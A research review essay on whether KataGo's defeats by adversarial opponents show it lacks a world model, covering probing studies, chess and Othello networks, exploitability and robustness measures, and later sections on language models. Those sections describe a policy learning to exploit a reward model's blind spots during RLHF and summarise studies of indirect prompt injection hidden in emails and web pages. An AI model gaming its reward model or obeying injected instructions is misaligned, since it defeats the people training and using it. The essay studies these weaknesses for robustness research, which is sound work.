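Even a fair contest would measure only how often professionals and programs fall for an attack. People often conclude from KataGo's defeats that a program that loses a won game to an amateur never had a model of Go, only a large stock of habits. Whether that follows depends on what counts as a model. Some researchers look for a representation of the current situation inside the network, while others test whether the network's behaviour fits the rules of its world.

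### A picture inside the network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a world model by what happens inside the network. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way with a camera. Between the camera image and the motor commands, its network may compute numbers that give the robot's position on a floor plan. The floor plan is a simplified image of the real room:

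```
living room --> camera image --> internal activity --> motor commands
     |                                  |
     |                                  v
     +--------------------------->  floor plan
```

In symbols, w is the state of the world, α(w) is what the network observes, and f₁ is the first part of the network's computation. The network contains a world model if

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

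holds to a good approximation. Here φ(w) is the simplified description of the world, and g is a simple function that reads this description from the network's internal activity. Researchers usually require g to be linear, so that each number in the description is a weighted sum of the internal values. They call such a function a probe and fit it to examples. If g could be as complicated as they liked, it might work out the floor plan by itself from activity that contained little more than the raw image.

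Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input, and as emergent only if none could read it from the output. It is causal if the output depends on it. They illustrate this with a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When those researchers held the unit at one, the network generated positive text, and at zero, negative text. A world model can also be local, meaning it holds for only some states of the world.

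This definition is deliberately weak. It does not require a network to predict the effects of actions, and the model needs to explain only part of what the network does.

### Behaviour that fits the rules

Li and colleagues do not accept good behaviour as proof of a world model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of all possible move sequences, and they see little point in calling that table a model of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) do use behaviour to test for a world model, but they argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that the usual tests are far too easy. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random still chooses a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

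They propose two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If the sequences lead to different states, it should find the continuations that are legal in one state but not in the other, even when these are many moves long. A perfect model scores 1 on both tests.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between the 4,580 intersections on their map of Manhattan. Some networks were trained only on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with travel costs varied to imitate traffic, and some on random walks. All of them produced a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. For the last two columns of the table, the researchers replaced a share of each network's turns with random legal ones and checked whether it still reached the destination along real streets.

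| Training routes | Location read correctly by a probe | Same-state test | Different-state test | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varying costs | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. One detour in every hundred turns reduced the share of its routes that were valid from 99% to 69%.

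The researchers also reconstructed the street map that each network's directions implied. Even the random-walk network's map contained flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. As a control, they inserted random mistakes into correct directions at the same rate as the network's own mistakes. The resulting map stayed much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were systematic rather than random.

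An incoherent model costs a network little while its journeys follow familiar routes. The strange moves of KataGo's adversary acted like detours.

### Legal moves that provoke illegal ones

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used an adversary to search for such failures. They trained 24 networks to continue chess games, using six collections of games and four training methods. Each game was a list of moves, such as e2e4 for a piece moving from e2 to e4. Six networks learned only to predict the next part of a move. For the other 18, the researchers added information about which moves were legal, where the pieces stood, or both. They call a network sound if its next move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves.

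The adversary plays White, makes only legal moves, and succeeds if the network replies with an illegal one. The strongest version chooses its move by

best attack = the legal move a that maximises the probability of the likeliest illegal reply to a

It needs only one step of lookahead and access to the network's probabilities, with no training, whereas the KataGo adversary had to learn to set up a capture more than a hundred moves in advance.

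Networks trained on the larger collections made legal moves in 99.75% to 99.98% of ordinary test positions. That is much better than guessing, since a typical chess position allows only a few dozen of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. The table shows how often networks trained only to predict the next part of a move replied to each opponent with an illegal move. At each step, the networks chose among their four most likely continuations.

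| Training games | White plays random moves | White plays moves the network itself suggests | White plays the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 2 million random | 89% | 75% | 99.5% |
| 10 million random | 70% | 32% | 96% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 95% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 8 million by chess programs | 33% | 26% | 79% |
| 16 million by people online | 25% | 62% | 65% |

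None of the 24 networks was sound, but the amount and type of training made a large difference. When the network trained on online games always chose its most likely continuation, the strongest attack succeeded only about 39% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this network looked sound because it steered games towards familiar positions. They tested this by starting games with 60 random legal moves, and the attack's success rate rose to 86%.

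Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on random data recovered more of the true structure, but the chess results don't show that training on random games generally prevents these failures. Even after 60 random moves, the network trained on people's games failed less often than the one trained on 10 million random games, which failed 97% of the time when moves were chosen the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of games differed in size as well as type.

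The success rates also overstate how much the networks failed to learn, because a single illegal reply loses the whole game. A network that has to reply 70 times and has a 95% chance of getting each reply right will still fail in about 97% of games. A high success rate proves that a network is unsound, but the network may have learned most of the rules.

A better sign of missing structure is that many networks became extremely unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest training games. Whether a bishop move is legal does not depend on how long the game has lasted, so a network that relied only on a representation of the board should not have had this problem.

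### When the board is there but does little

Balogh and Jelasity also used linear probes to read the board from each network's last layer, predicting which piece, if any, was on each square. If the network used this board to choose its moves, an adversary that made the board less accurate should also have provoked illegal moves. But that attack was much weaker than the direct one, and it sometimes did worse than letting the network choose both sides' moves.

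In the three networks trained on the largest datasets to predict the next part of a move, only 14% to 19% of the illegal replies to this attack would have been legal on the board that the probe read from the network's activity. So in most cases, that activity contained enough information to rule out the illegal move, but the network still produced it. Training the network and the probe together hardly improved soundness.

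Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the extracted boards have no causal role in most of the models. They also found that last-layer changes that would improve the probe's reading were almost at right angles to those that would improve the choice of move. This is weaker evidence, since unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to a right angle. A network may also use a representation of the board in its middle layers and leave only an unused copy in the last. Li and colleagues point out that a transformer can read and write a world model at several layers, so an effective intervention may have to change more than one.

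Research on Othello shows that a network can use an internal representation of the board and still rely on shortcuts. Othello players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any line of opposing discs trapped between two of their own. In 2022, Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and others trained a network on lists of moves, so it had to infer each disc's current colour. A probe could read the board from the network's internal activity. They and other researchers argued that this representation affected the network's predictions.

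But Li and colleagues acknowledge that later investigations found various brittle heuristics in the same network. One such heuristic might treat a corner as unavailable early in the game, which is usually right whatever the rest of the board looks like. If the network combines such rules with an internal representation of the board, its errors can come from the rules even when the representation is correct.

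Training data affected the Othello networks too. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on artificial games passed both of their strict tests and played almost perfectly after detours. One trained on championship games failed both tests and broke down as soon as it faced detours. The two networks had scored about equally on the older tests, which checked the next move and probed for the board. Championship games are poor training data for learning which moves are legal, because a network can't tell whether a move was never played because it was illegal or because it was bad.

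Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models of different designs on Othello. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board using very similar internal features. This makes the board representation unlikely to be an accident of one network, but it doesn't show how much the models' moves depended on it.

### Which model could KataGo be missing?

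Li and colleagues' conditions are harder to apply to KataGo because its network receives the board as an input. Finding the stones' positions inside the network with a probe would not be evidence of a world model, since the network did not have to learn them. The network also predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game, so a representation of future territory would not count as emergent.

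Which stones belong to the same group and how many liberties a large group has are more interesting candidates for probing, because the input marks liberties only up to three. Nobody appears to have tested whether KataGo computes either in a form that a simple probe can read and that affects its moves. The channels at layer 26 that react to closed loops are a possible place to look.

Suppose the network counts liberties by a method that fails only on large loops. Under the definition of Li and colleagues, this could be a local world model that covers positions without large loops. It would also be a brittle representation, since it matches the real concept in common cases but not in rare ones. A representation can therefore be both brittle and a world model with a limited range, so evidence for either description is not evidence against the other.

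KataGo also has a model of the game that it did not have to learn. When its search tries a move, ordinary code places the stone, removes any captured group and checks whether the move is legal. Li and colleagues give AlphaZero as an example of a system whose designers supplied the model of the game. Unlike the chess networks, KataGo can't play an illegal move. It also can't be wrong about what happens when an opponent fills a group's last liberty. Its failures lie in the network's judgement of the positions that the search reaches and its choice of which moves the search should examine.

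This division probably explains why KataGo's confidence collapses so late. Once the search reaches positions where the loop has been captured, the code removes those stones from the board, and the network no longer has to predict whether they will live. In one game that Wang and colleagues plotted, KataGo's estimated chance of winning swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before it settled near zero. During those moves, the players repeatedly captured and recaptured a stone, which may have put the loop's capture within the search's range on some moves and beyond it on others.

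An exact model of the rules is not enough to play well. A beginner can learn the rules of Go in a few minutes and still be unable to tell whether a group will live. The claim that KataGo has no model of Go must therefore be about the concepts that players build on the rules, such as connection and life. Chess masters who missed a short mate found it easily once the familiar mate was no longer available, which showed that they had the relevant concept as well as the rules. KataGo also had the rules, but it did not show that it had the relevant concept.

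The same-state test can be adapted to both KataGo and human chess players. In Go, the order of earlier moves matters only for the rules against repetition, and history rarely matters in chess either. Yet Lan and colleagues identified a position in which KataGo missed a large capture after one previous move but found it after another. Chess players took about twice as long to find a mate if they had first seen a similar position with a more familiar solution. The human result is a delay rather than an error, but in both cases irrelevant history affected performance.

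### What one failure can refute

KataGo's defeats do not by themselves show that it has no world model. A single misjudged loop is enough to refute the claim that the network judges every legal position correctly. But one would expect a network with a partial model to fail in positions outside that model's range.

Good performance doesn't prove that a program has a world model either. A program that chooses legal moves almost all the time may still contain no information about the board, as in the game with seven very tall columns. To decide between a partial model and none, researchers need to know how the errors are distributed and what removes them. Errors that appear in one kind of position and disappear after a small, relevant change suggest that the network has a model with a gap, while errors scattered across ordinary positions would suggest that it has little or no model.

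KataGo's errors on loops are mostly of the second sort. Changing a few stones, or even one, can break the loop and remove the error while leaving the position almost the same. This is hard to explain if the program has only memorised games, because the edited positions were not in its training games either. It is easier to explain if the network has a usable concept of a group that fails when the group forms a loop.

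The same caution applies to human errors. If missing one mate proved that a player had no model of chess, then every candidate master who looked at the position with two mates would have no such model. Few people would accept that conclusion, mainly because the same players do well in thousands of other positions. Anyone who defends the masters on these grounds needs a further reason not to defend KataGo in the same way.

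### The case for a difference in kind

Some researchers and commentators think these failures differ in kind from human errors. Wang and colleagues write that KataGo fails in ways "quite different from human-like mistakes", but they say this while comparing their work with earlier attacks on simulated robots. They did not compare KataGo's errors with a collection of human ones.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who collaborated on the attack, described it to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) said that an average player could defeat these programs with an unusual style that "would cause no difficulty to a human opponent". He thought the results suggested that apparently superhuman performance may sometimes be illusory, because deep learning systems may fail in situations unlike their training data. The player who demonstrated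 the attack was a strong amateur rather than an average player, although others have since copied it. The attack does not disprove that the programs have superhuman strength in ordinary play, but Russell meant more than that by "superhuman".

In his testimony, Russell discusses the lack of a coherent world model in ChatGPT, but he does not claim that the Go programs lack one. One of his examples is that ChatGPT said an elephant is bigger than a cat and then said neither is bigger than the other. He calls this evidence anecdotal. He describes AlphaGo as a traditional program that explores a tree of future moves, with neural networks to choose the branches and evaluate the positions.

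In his February 2023 essay *David beats Go-liath*, Gary Marcus, a scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, wrote that adversarial attacks had repeatedly shown that these systems do not do what people do. He had long wondered whether AlphaGo understood Go deeply or relied partly on massive data, and he took the defeats as a reminder that nobody can be sure such systems will extend what they have learned to new circumstances.

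Russell and Marcus were commenting on the same experiment, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Later research has also weakened part of Marcus's argument. Adversarial images calculated from ordinary networks seemed to affect only machines, but images calculated from more robust networks changed most people's answers too.

A stronger case for a difference in kind would combine three comparisons. KataGo fails at a task that much weaker players can probably handle, whereas chess players below master level did no better than the masters on the position with two mates. KataGo also misjudges who is winning, while the masters only overlooked a quicker win. Finally, the masters could find the short mate in a slightly different position without teaching, whereas KataGo's network needs retraining.

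Each of these contrasts has a weakness. Experts sometimes choose familiar moves that lose by force, so their errors are not always harmless. KataGo can correct some of its errors without retraining by searching longer, much as a person might by thinking again. And nobody has searched for human blind spots as thoroughly. In a message that Marcus reports, Adam Gleave, one of the attack's inventors, explained that the team first built by hand a board position that KataGo badly misjudged, then trained an attacker. Psychologists also build positions by hand to mislead chess experts, but they have had no way to train an attacker against those experts.

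The alternative is that human experts and KataGo both have brittle concepts. Among the chess specialists who knew when a standard pawn advance works and the usual exception to it, most went wrong when the exception did not apply. Their rule was accurate in the positions they normally met, as KataGo's judgement of groups is in its own usual positions. On this view, the two failures have the same general cause but differ in how inaccurate the concept is and in what else the agent can use to correct it. The evidence fits this view better than it fits the claim that KataGo has no model, but it does not establish that KataGo's concept is as accurate as a good player's.

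### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

KataGo's trouble with loops has also become evidence in a dispute about natural abstractions. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, some concepts fit the world so well that any capable learner will arrive at them. A learner could form countless concepts close to that of a tree, such as one that excludes a few particular trees, but it should tend to learn the ordinary one. If the hypothesis is true, a well-trained network should share many concepts with people, which should make its errors easier for them to predict.

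In the online discussion where Wu explained the trouble with loops, a defender of the hypothesis said that natural abstractions are real but hard to find. A critic replied that this is close to a contradiction, because a concept that is no easier to find than a corrupted version of it is not natural in any useful sense. The critic considered KataGo strong evidence against the hypothesis, since the program seemed to have learned a concept that matches liberties almost everywhere in normal play but differs just enough to let a much weaker player win.

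The defender conceded that the result weakens the hypothesis but still argued that the network had almost learned the right concept. On this view, learners don't acquire such concepts automatically, so designers have to train for them.

Wu's explanation suggests that the network might learn the corrupted concept because a count that fails on loops is easier for it to compute. Which concept is natural then depends on the learner as well as the game.

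The evidence on convergence is mixed. The seven Othello models that Yuan and Søgaard tested learned similar features of the board, as the hypothesis would predict. But Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo misjudge loops as KataGo does, so separately trained programs can also converge on a similar mistake. An Othello network needs the layout of the board for every move, whereas a Go network could play thousands of games without needing to judge a large loop correctly. Learners may therefore converge on whatever their usual tasks require, and agree beyond those tasks only if their shortcuts happen to match.

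That would also apply to people. Go players use the rule of thumb about the diagonal points around an eye because it is quick and nearly always right, but it misleads them about some loops. Most of them can also fall back on the definition of a capture when the rule looks doubtful. If the defender is right that deliberate training brings networks closer to the true concepts, robust training should remove whole families of errors at once. So far, each new defence in Go has mainly stopped the attacks that prompted it. Both sides also assume that KataGo counts liberties in the way Wu suggests, which remains unproven.

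### Revising a model

Another participant in an online discussion of the attack argued that a person who loses this way once or twice will realise they have misunderstood something and try to work out what went wrong, whereas KataGo can lose the same way over and over. On this view, KataGo's problem is more that it can't detect when its model is wrong than that it lacks a model.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, make revision central to their account of world models. Their definition is stronger than Li and colleagues' because it includes an environment's rules, its causes and how it changes. They also argue that tests should measure how quickly an agent builds and corrects such a model, not only what it has learned from a large dataset.

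They describe learning as an update of beliefs at several levels. Ω₁ is a model of one particular environment, Ω₂ contains more general principles, and e is a new observation:

P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × …

The first factor favours models that explain what the agent has just seen. The second favours models that fit its general principles, so a few observations can be enough when those principles are good. A Go player who unexpectedly loses a loop might keep the general principle that a group dies when it runs out of liberties and revise only the belief that this kind of group is safe. The player would then also learn something about loops of other shapes.

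KataGo's search code contains the general principle, but the network changes only through retraining on many examples. More examples could make the network judge loops more accurately without letting it revise those judgements any faster.

Ying and colleagues propose measuring revision with games whose rules or goals are partly hidden and may change during play. Players get a limited number of attempts, and researchers compare how efficiently people and programs improve. In one existing test, AutumnBench, an agent first explores a small grid world without a goal. It then has to fill in missing parts of a scene, spot an event that breaks the rules, and make a plan. In one world, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink, which the agent has to discover for itself. In another set of games without instructions, people generally learned to play within minutes.

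Such tests could show how many examples an agent needs, which a win rate at Go cannot. However, they would favor people over machines. Ying and colleagues want the games to be intuitive for ordinary players, so the games will reward expectations that people already have about objects and causes. Ying and colleagues also acknowledge that a system might adapt quickly without any structured world model, so researchers would still have to examine a successful system's internal workings to find out how it adapted.

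People do not always revise well either, as the bridge experts showed when researchers changed the rules of their game. Expertise can slow revision within the expert's own field, even though people in general learn new games quickly. KataGo should therefore be compared with people whose habits have also formed over thousands of games, rather than with people in general.

A variant of Go could test both KataGo and human professionals. Suppose the left and right edges of the board were joined, as if the board were wrapped around a cylinder. Any chain of stones that ran all the way round would form a loop, so large loops would be far more common. Programmers could change the rules in KataGo's search exactly, and professionals could learn them from a one-sentence explanation. Both would start with judgements formed on the flat board, and researchers could count how many games each needed to stop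 misjudging the loops.

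## What a claim of robustness must state

People who rely on a program like KataGo need to know how badly it can fail, whatever its network represents. Game theory has a standard measure for this. An agent's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent gains against it, beyond what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here π is the agent's way of playing, u(σ, π) is the average payoff of an opponent σ against it, and v is the opponent's payoff under perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 1/4.

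Nobody can calculate the maximum for KataGo, because that would require finding the best reply to it in a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Wang and colleagues note that exact calculation is feasible only in some much smaller games. But any real opponent's results give a lower bound, since the best opponent must do at least as well. If the players take each colour equally often, v is 0 in Go too. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. A failed attack provides no upper bound, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

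An agent can be highly exploitable without having a blind spot. A perfect player would presumably beat KataGo nearly every time just by playing better, so every current Go program and every person is probably close to maximally exploitable. The cyclic attack is informative because it lets a poor player win almost as often as a perfect one would.

### Why a rating hides the problem

The Elo scale converts a win rate p into a rating difference:

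D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = 400 × log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 620

By this formula, the adversary is about 620 points stronger than KataGo. KataGo was rated about 4,500 even with far less search, so the adversary's rating would be above 5,100. The best human, rated 3,845, should then win roughly one game in 1,500 against the adversary, but novices beat it.

The adversary beats KataGo more often than not, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary, so no set of ratings can give the higher number to the more frequent winner in all three pairings. KataGo's rating barely changes as long as few of its opponents know the attack.

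### Three definitions of a robust program

Tseng and colleagues judged their repaired programs by three definitions of robustness, based on the abilities of ordinary people, the resources an attacker needs, and the effect of more search.

Under one definition, a system is human-robust in a given environment if nobody could substantially improve its results by handing some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person doesn't have to foresee the system's failures. But the person gets no hindsight and must do better consistently and on purpose. This rules out lucky guesses, as well as some beginners' habit of capturing stones that are already dead, which can accidentally remove stones that an attacker needs. In Go, the simplest test of a substantial improvement is whether it turns a loss into a win. The phrase "ordinary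 skill" comes from patent law, and researchers can set a different standard by substituting professionals or world champions.

The definition specifies an environment because no program could meet it in every conceivable environment. For example, an opponent might be far stronger than the program but resign as soon as it detects a human. A person could always do better than the program against that opponent, for reasons unrelated to skill at Go. Tseng and colleagues considered only opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of compute and grey-box access. None of the repaired programs was human-robust even against these.

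Training-compute robustness is the least compute that anyone would need to train a successful attacker:

R(p) = min { compute to train σ : σ beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games }

The attacker σ may not use more compute per move than the program does. KataGo's May 2024 network lost 75% of its games at 4,096 visits to an adversary trained with 9% as much compute as the network, so the network's R(0.25) is at most 9% of its training compute. A method that needs less compute may exist, so experiments can give only an upper bound on R, and they give only a lower bound on exploitability. A new attack can therefore make a program look worse on these measures but never better.

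The figure also depends on the attacker's access and on how compute is estimated. An attacker who has the weights can win half the games without any training by playing a copy of the program against the original. Wang and colleagues estimated that the original cyclic attack used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, while Tseng and colleagues put it at 10% because they had a higher estimate of the compute used to train the same KataGo network.

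Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. None of their repaired programs did well by this standard against the strongest adversaries. When the May 2024 network searched 16 times as much, the adversary's win rate fell from 75% to 56%. By a rough calculation, that is a gain of 150 Elo points, or under 40 per doubling of search. An earlier KataGo network gained nearly 200 points per doubling in ordinary play, although at much lower levels of search, where each doubling usually helps more.

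A program can do well on this measure and still do badly on the others. More search quickly protected KataGo from the gift attack, in which it gave up two stones that it couldn't recapture. But the attack took little compute to train, and an ordinary player would have avoided the mistake.

### People as the yardstick

A human-robust program may still have any weakness that people of ordinary skill share. KataGo's early passing might be acceptable by this standard, because a person could make the same mistake. A chess program that always missed the short mate when a smothered mate was also available might be acceptable too if "ordinary skill" meant that of candidate masters, none of whom found the short mate, but it would fail if the term meant the skill of grandmasters.

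Tseng and colleagues defend the standard on practical grounds. A program that meets it fails only where people would fail, so it creates no new vulnerabilities when it replaces them. The standard is a sensible minimum because hospitals and other institutions already have some safeguards, such as second opinions, against familiar human errors.

The definition of human-robustness doesn't require measuring people's own worst cases, which nobody has done. It compares people with the program only where the program fails, and researchers could put people in those situations now. For the loops in Go, they have so far relied on the judgement of strong players. The lack of measurements matters more for situations where people fail and the program doesn't. If a trained attacker found positions that professionals regularly misplay and KataGo doesn't, KataGo would be the safer choice there, but this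 wouldn't count in its favour under human-robustness.

Asking a person to take over at a particular moment in the test suggests that something there needs attention. Radiologists who were looking for something else often missed a breast mass, but almost none did when it appeared on a list of possible abnormalities. A request to take over reveals less than that list, but researchers should still mix the critical positions with harmless ones.

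The standard also ignores how often an attacker can use a weakness. An exploit that works on one copy of a program works on every copy until someone retrains it. People differ, and some will notice the trick the second time. An error that is tolerable in one person could therefore do much more harm in a widely used program. When an error would be unacceptable no matter who made it, a program needs an absolute standard instead of a human one.

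### A curiosity or a general weakness?

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier settings in which to achieve robustness. The programs are far better than people, attackers can only make legal moves, and playing well does not fundamentally conflict with resisting attack, because the game is a contest. If robustness is hard in Go, they expect it to be harder in open-ended settings.

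This inference is plausible but uncertain. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Playing strength and resistance to attack also conflicted in practice, since the program that went through nine rounds of attack and defence became weaker at ordinary Go.

In an online discussion of the attack, one participant called it a curiosity at best, arguing that the cause was probably the large loops that can form on a Go board and that new training would almost certainly remove the problem. Another replied that fixing the loops might end the matter in Go, but only because few people have any reason to look for the next weakness. This second participant suspected that the sceptics would not bet at 1,000 to 1 against a new one turning up after 50 researcher-years of searching, and asked them to name in advance which systems would be free of such flaws. The participant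 added that many people in 2015 would have predicted that such attacks would work on image classifiers but not on vastly superhuman Go programs.

Before work on the attack began, about half the people who offered Adam Gleave an opinion thought the team was extremely unlikely to find a vulnerability. The other half thought that vulnerabilities obviously existed and that demonstrating one was pointless. Gleave said the results led him to expect less improvement in robustness from larger and more capable systems.

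Later work in Go mostly supports the view that the weakness is general. Retraining stopped each known attack, but new adversaries then won with larger loops, and the gift attack doesn't involve loops at all. Patches could still suffice in the long run. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, since defending against any fixed attack takes little effort. The obstacle is the effort needed to find the attacks. No one has yet tested whether patches will suffice for KataGo's current networks.

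### Helper models with blind spots

One AI system can also exploit another during training, without any human attacker. Developers often train language models, the programs behind chatbots, by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has blind spots, the language model may learn to exploit them, much as the adversary learned to exploit KataGo.

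Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the same discussion that this was a serious problem. He argued that when the language model finds a flaw in the reward model, people can rate the resulting answers and developers can retrain the reward model on those ratings, so a fragile reward model mainly means that developers need human data more often. He also thought that occasionally learning to exploit the reward model would have little effect on how the language model behaved elsewhere, and that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make better use of their data.

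Gleave mostly agreed about this basic form of training. At worst, the language model would jump from one exploit to another and be useless, but probably not dangerous. He disagreed about how much human data it would need. Fragile helpers might make that amount grow exponentially instead of linearly, and some tasks might need far more than others. More importantly, retraining works only if people can recognise a bad answer, which they can't do when the answers are too complex for them to judge. Gleave suggested that a helper might then learn to say "I don't know" when given a misleading answer, which could be easier than judging every answer correctly.

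Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the case on which the two largely agree. They trained a small language model to maximise

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to request x. The second term penalises the model π for moving away from its starting point π₀, which limits how far it can go in pursuit of a flawed score. After each round, a much larger model stood in for the human judges and compared new answers, and the researchers retrained the reward model on the results.

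Over four rounds, the reward models became harder to exploit and the answers improved. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds helped most. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth with every method. This fits Greenblatt's view that retraining keeps the problem under control. Four rounds are too few to show how fast the need for data grows. The experiment also can't test Gleave's main worry, because the simulated judge could always give a verdict and the researchers used the same judge to measure success. A language model that learned to fool both the reward model and the judge would have scored higher.

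### Are larger language models harder to mislead?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether these problems shrink as models improve, and found that larger models were not consistently harder to fool. They used two families of models, with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained the models to sort texts, for example into spam and legitimate email, and then added short strings designed to cause errors. In one family, the attack on film reviews fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model over 50 times larger than another was easier to fool, and when the task was to compare word lengths, size made no difference.

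Howe and colleagues also compared the compute needed for attack and defence. When both sides doubled their compute, the attacker gained. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so the team thinks defenders of much larger models might eventually have the advantage.

On some tasks, larger models do worse. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate or edit texts containing stray notes such as "output as JSON", which the models were supposed to treat as part of the text. In one family of models answering without reasoning first, the pass rate fell from about 66% for the smallest to 38% for the largest. The larger models were more likely to treat the notes as instructions. Like the Go networks that became more vulnerable as they grew stronger, they may have overapplied a tendency that usually helps them. Targeted training recovered part of the loss,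 so the trend isn't inevitable.

Tests that deliberately attack AI models have found only a weak relationship between capability and robustness. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models with instructions hidden in emails, web pages and code. Every model failed sometimes, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that scored higher on a difficult science test tended to fail less often, but the correlation was only −0.31, and with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. The paper concludes that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025),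 which describes an earlier competition, also found little or no consistent link between capability and robustness.

The pattern is similar for mistakes that aren't meant to deceive. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on office and software tasks in which some information was missing, irrelevant or wrong. On average, scores fell by 22% on one set of tasks and 26% on the other. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others, but with ten models the overall trend was not statistically significant. Two DeepSeek models with almost the same general ability lost 4% and 47% on the first set. In *INFUSE* (2026), another test of hidden instructions, GPT-5 followed the instructions in 26% of trials, the later GPT-5.4 in 13%, and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8%.

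### Does more time to reason help?

Many recent language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and letting them reason for longer resembles giving KataGo more visits. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave two OpenAI models arithmetic problems along with text meant to make them answer 42. The longer the models reasoned, the less often the attack worked, and in many cases its success rate approached zero. The models had no special training against these attacks. Longer reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could find wordings that the rules did not clearly forbid.

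Longer reasoning also helped less with altered images. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that attacks on images in the OpenAI study still succeeded 39% of the time at the longest reasoning shown, down from 46%. They suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can already make some sense of the altered input. To test this, they told three models with different amounts of adversarial training to ignore misleading text in a picture. The instruction made the most robust model much harder to attack, had no clear effect on the middle one, and made the least robust one easier to attack. KataGo's search may face a similar limit, since it relies on the network's evaluation of the positions the search reaches.

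Other results depend on what the attacker can see and on the model. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, 2025) found that longer reasoning consistently made models less robust when attackers had access to the reasoning. In *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), models that reasoned first were less robust to faulty information in most settings, and sometimes invented explanations that made it seem sensible. Su and colleagues found that reasoning hurt small and medium-sized models but helped some larger ones with a different design.

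The clearest recent gain in robustness comes from *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), which tested shopping agents in purpose-built online shops that steered customers away from the best product with sponsored listings, delayed prices and similar methods. GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product 52% of the time with little reasoning and 90% with a lot. But in a shop with over 2,000 products, the same model with a lot of reasoning bought the best product 90% of the time without the steering and 0% with it. In all 50 failures, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought something acceptable.

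Chess players make a similar mistake when they settle for the first good move. The remedy resembled telling an expert exactly what to check. When the researchers required the model to follow a procedure that included verifying its choice before buying, its success rate rose from 0% to 80%. Extra reasoning therefore helps if the model applies it to the right options, but it doesn't ensure that the model will look for them.

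### What to put in a claim

These results conflict partly because "robust" means something different in each study. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, recommend borrowing the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system, from computer security. If one model gives way at the first attempt and another at the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts scores them the same. The choice of attack also matters. Between the smallest and largest models of one family, the compute needed for a 50% success rate rose about 20-fold for a compute-heavy attack that uses the model's weights, but less than threefold for an attack that needs little compute, which is the one an attacker would choose.

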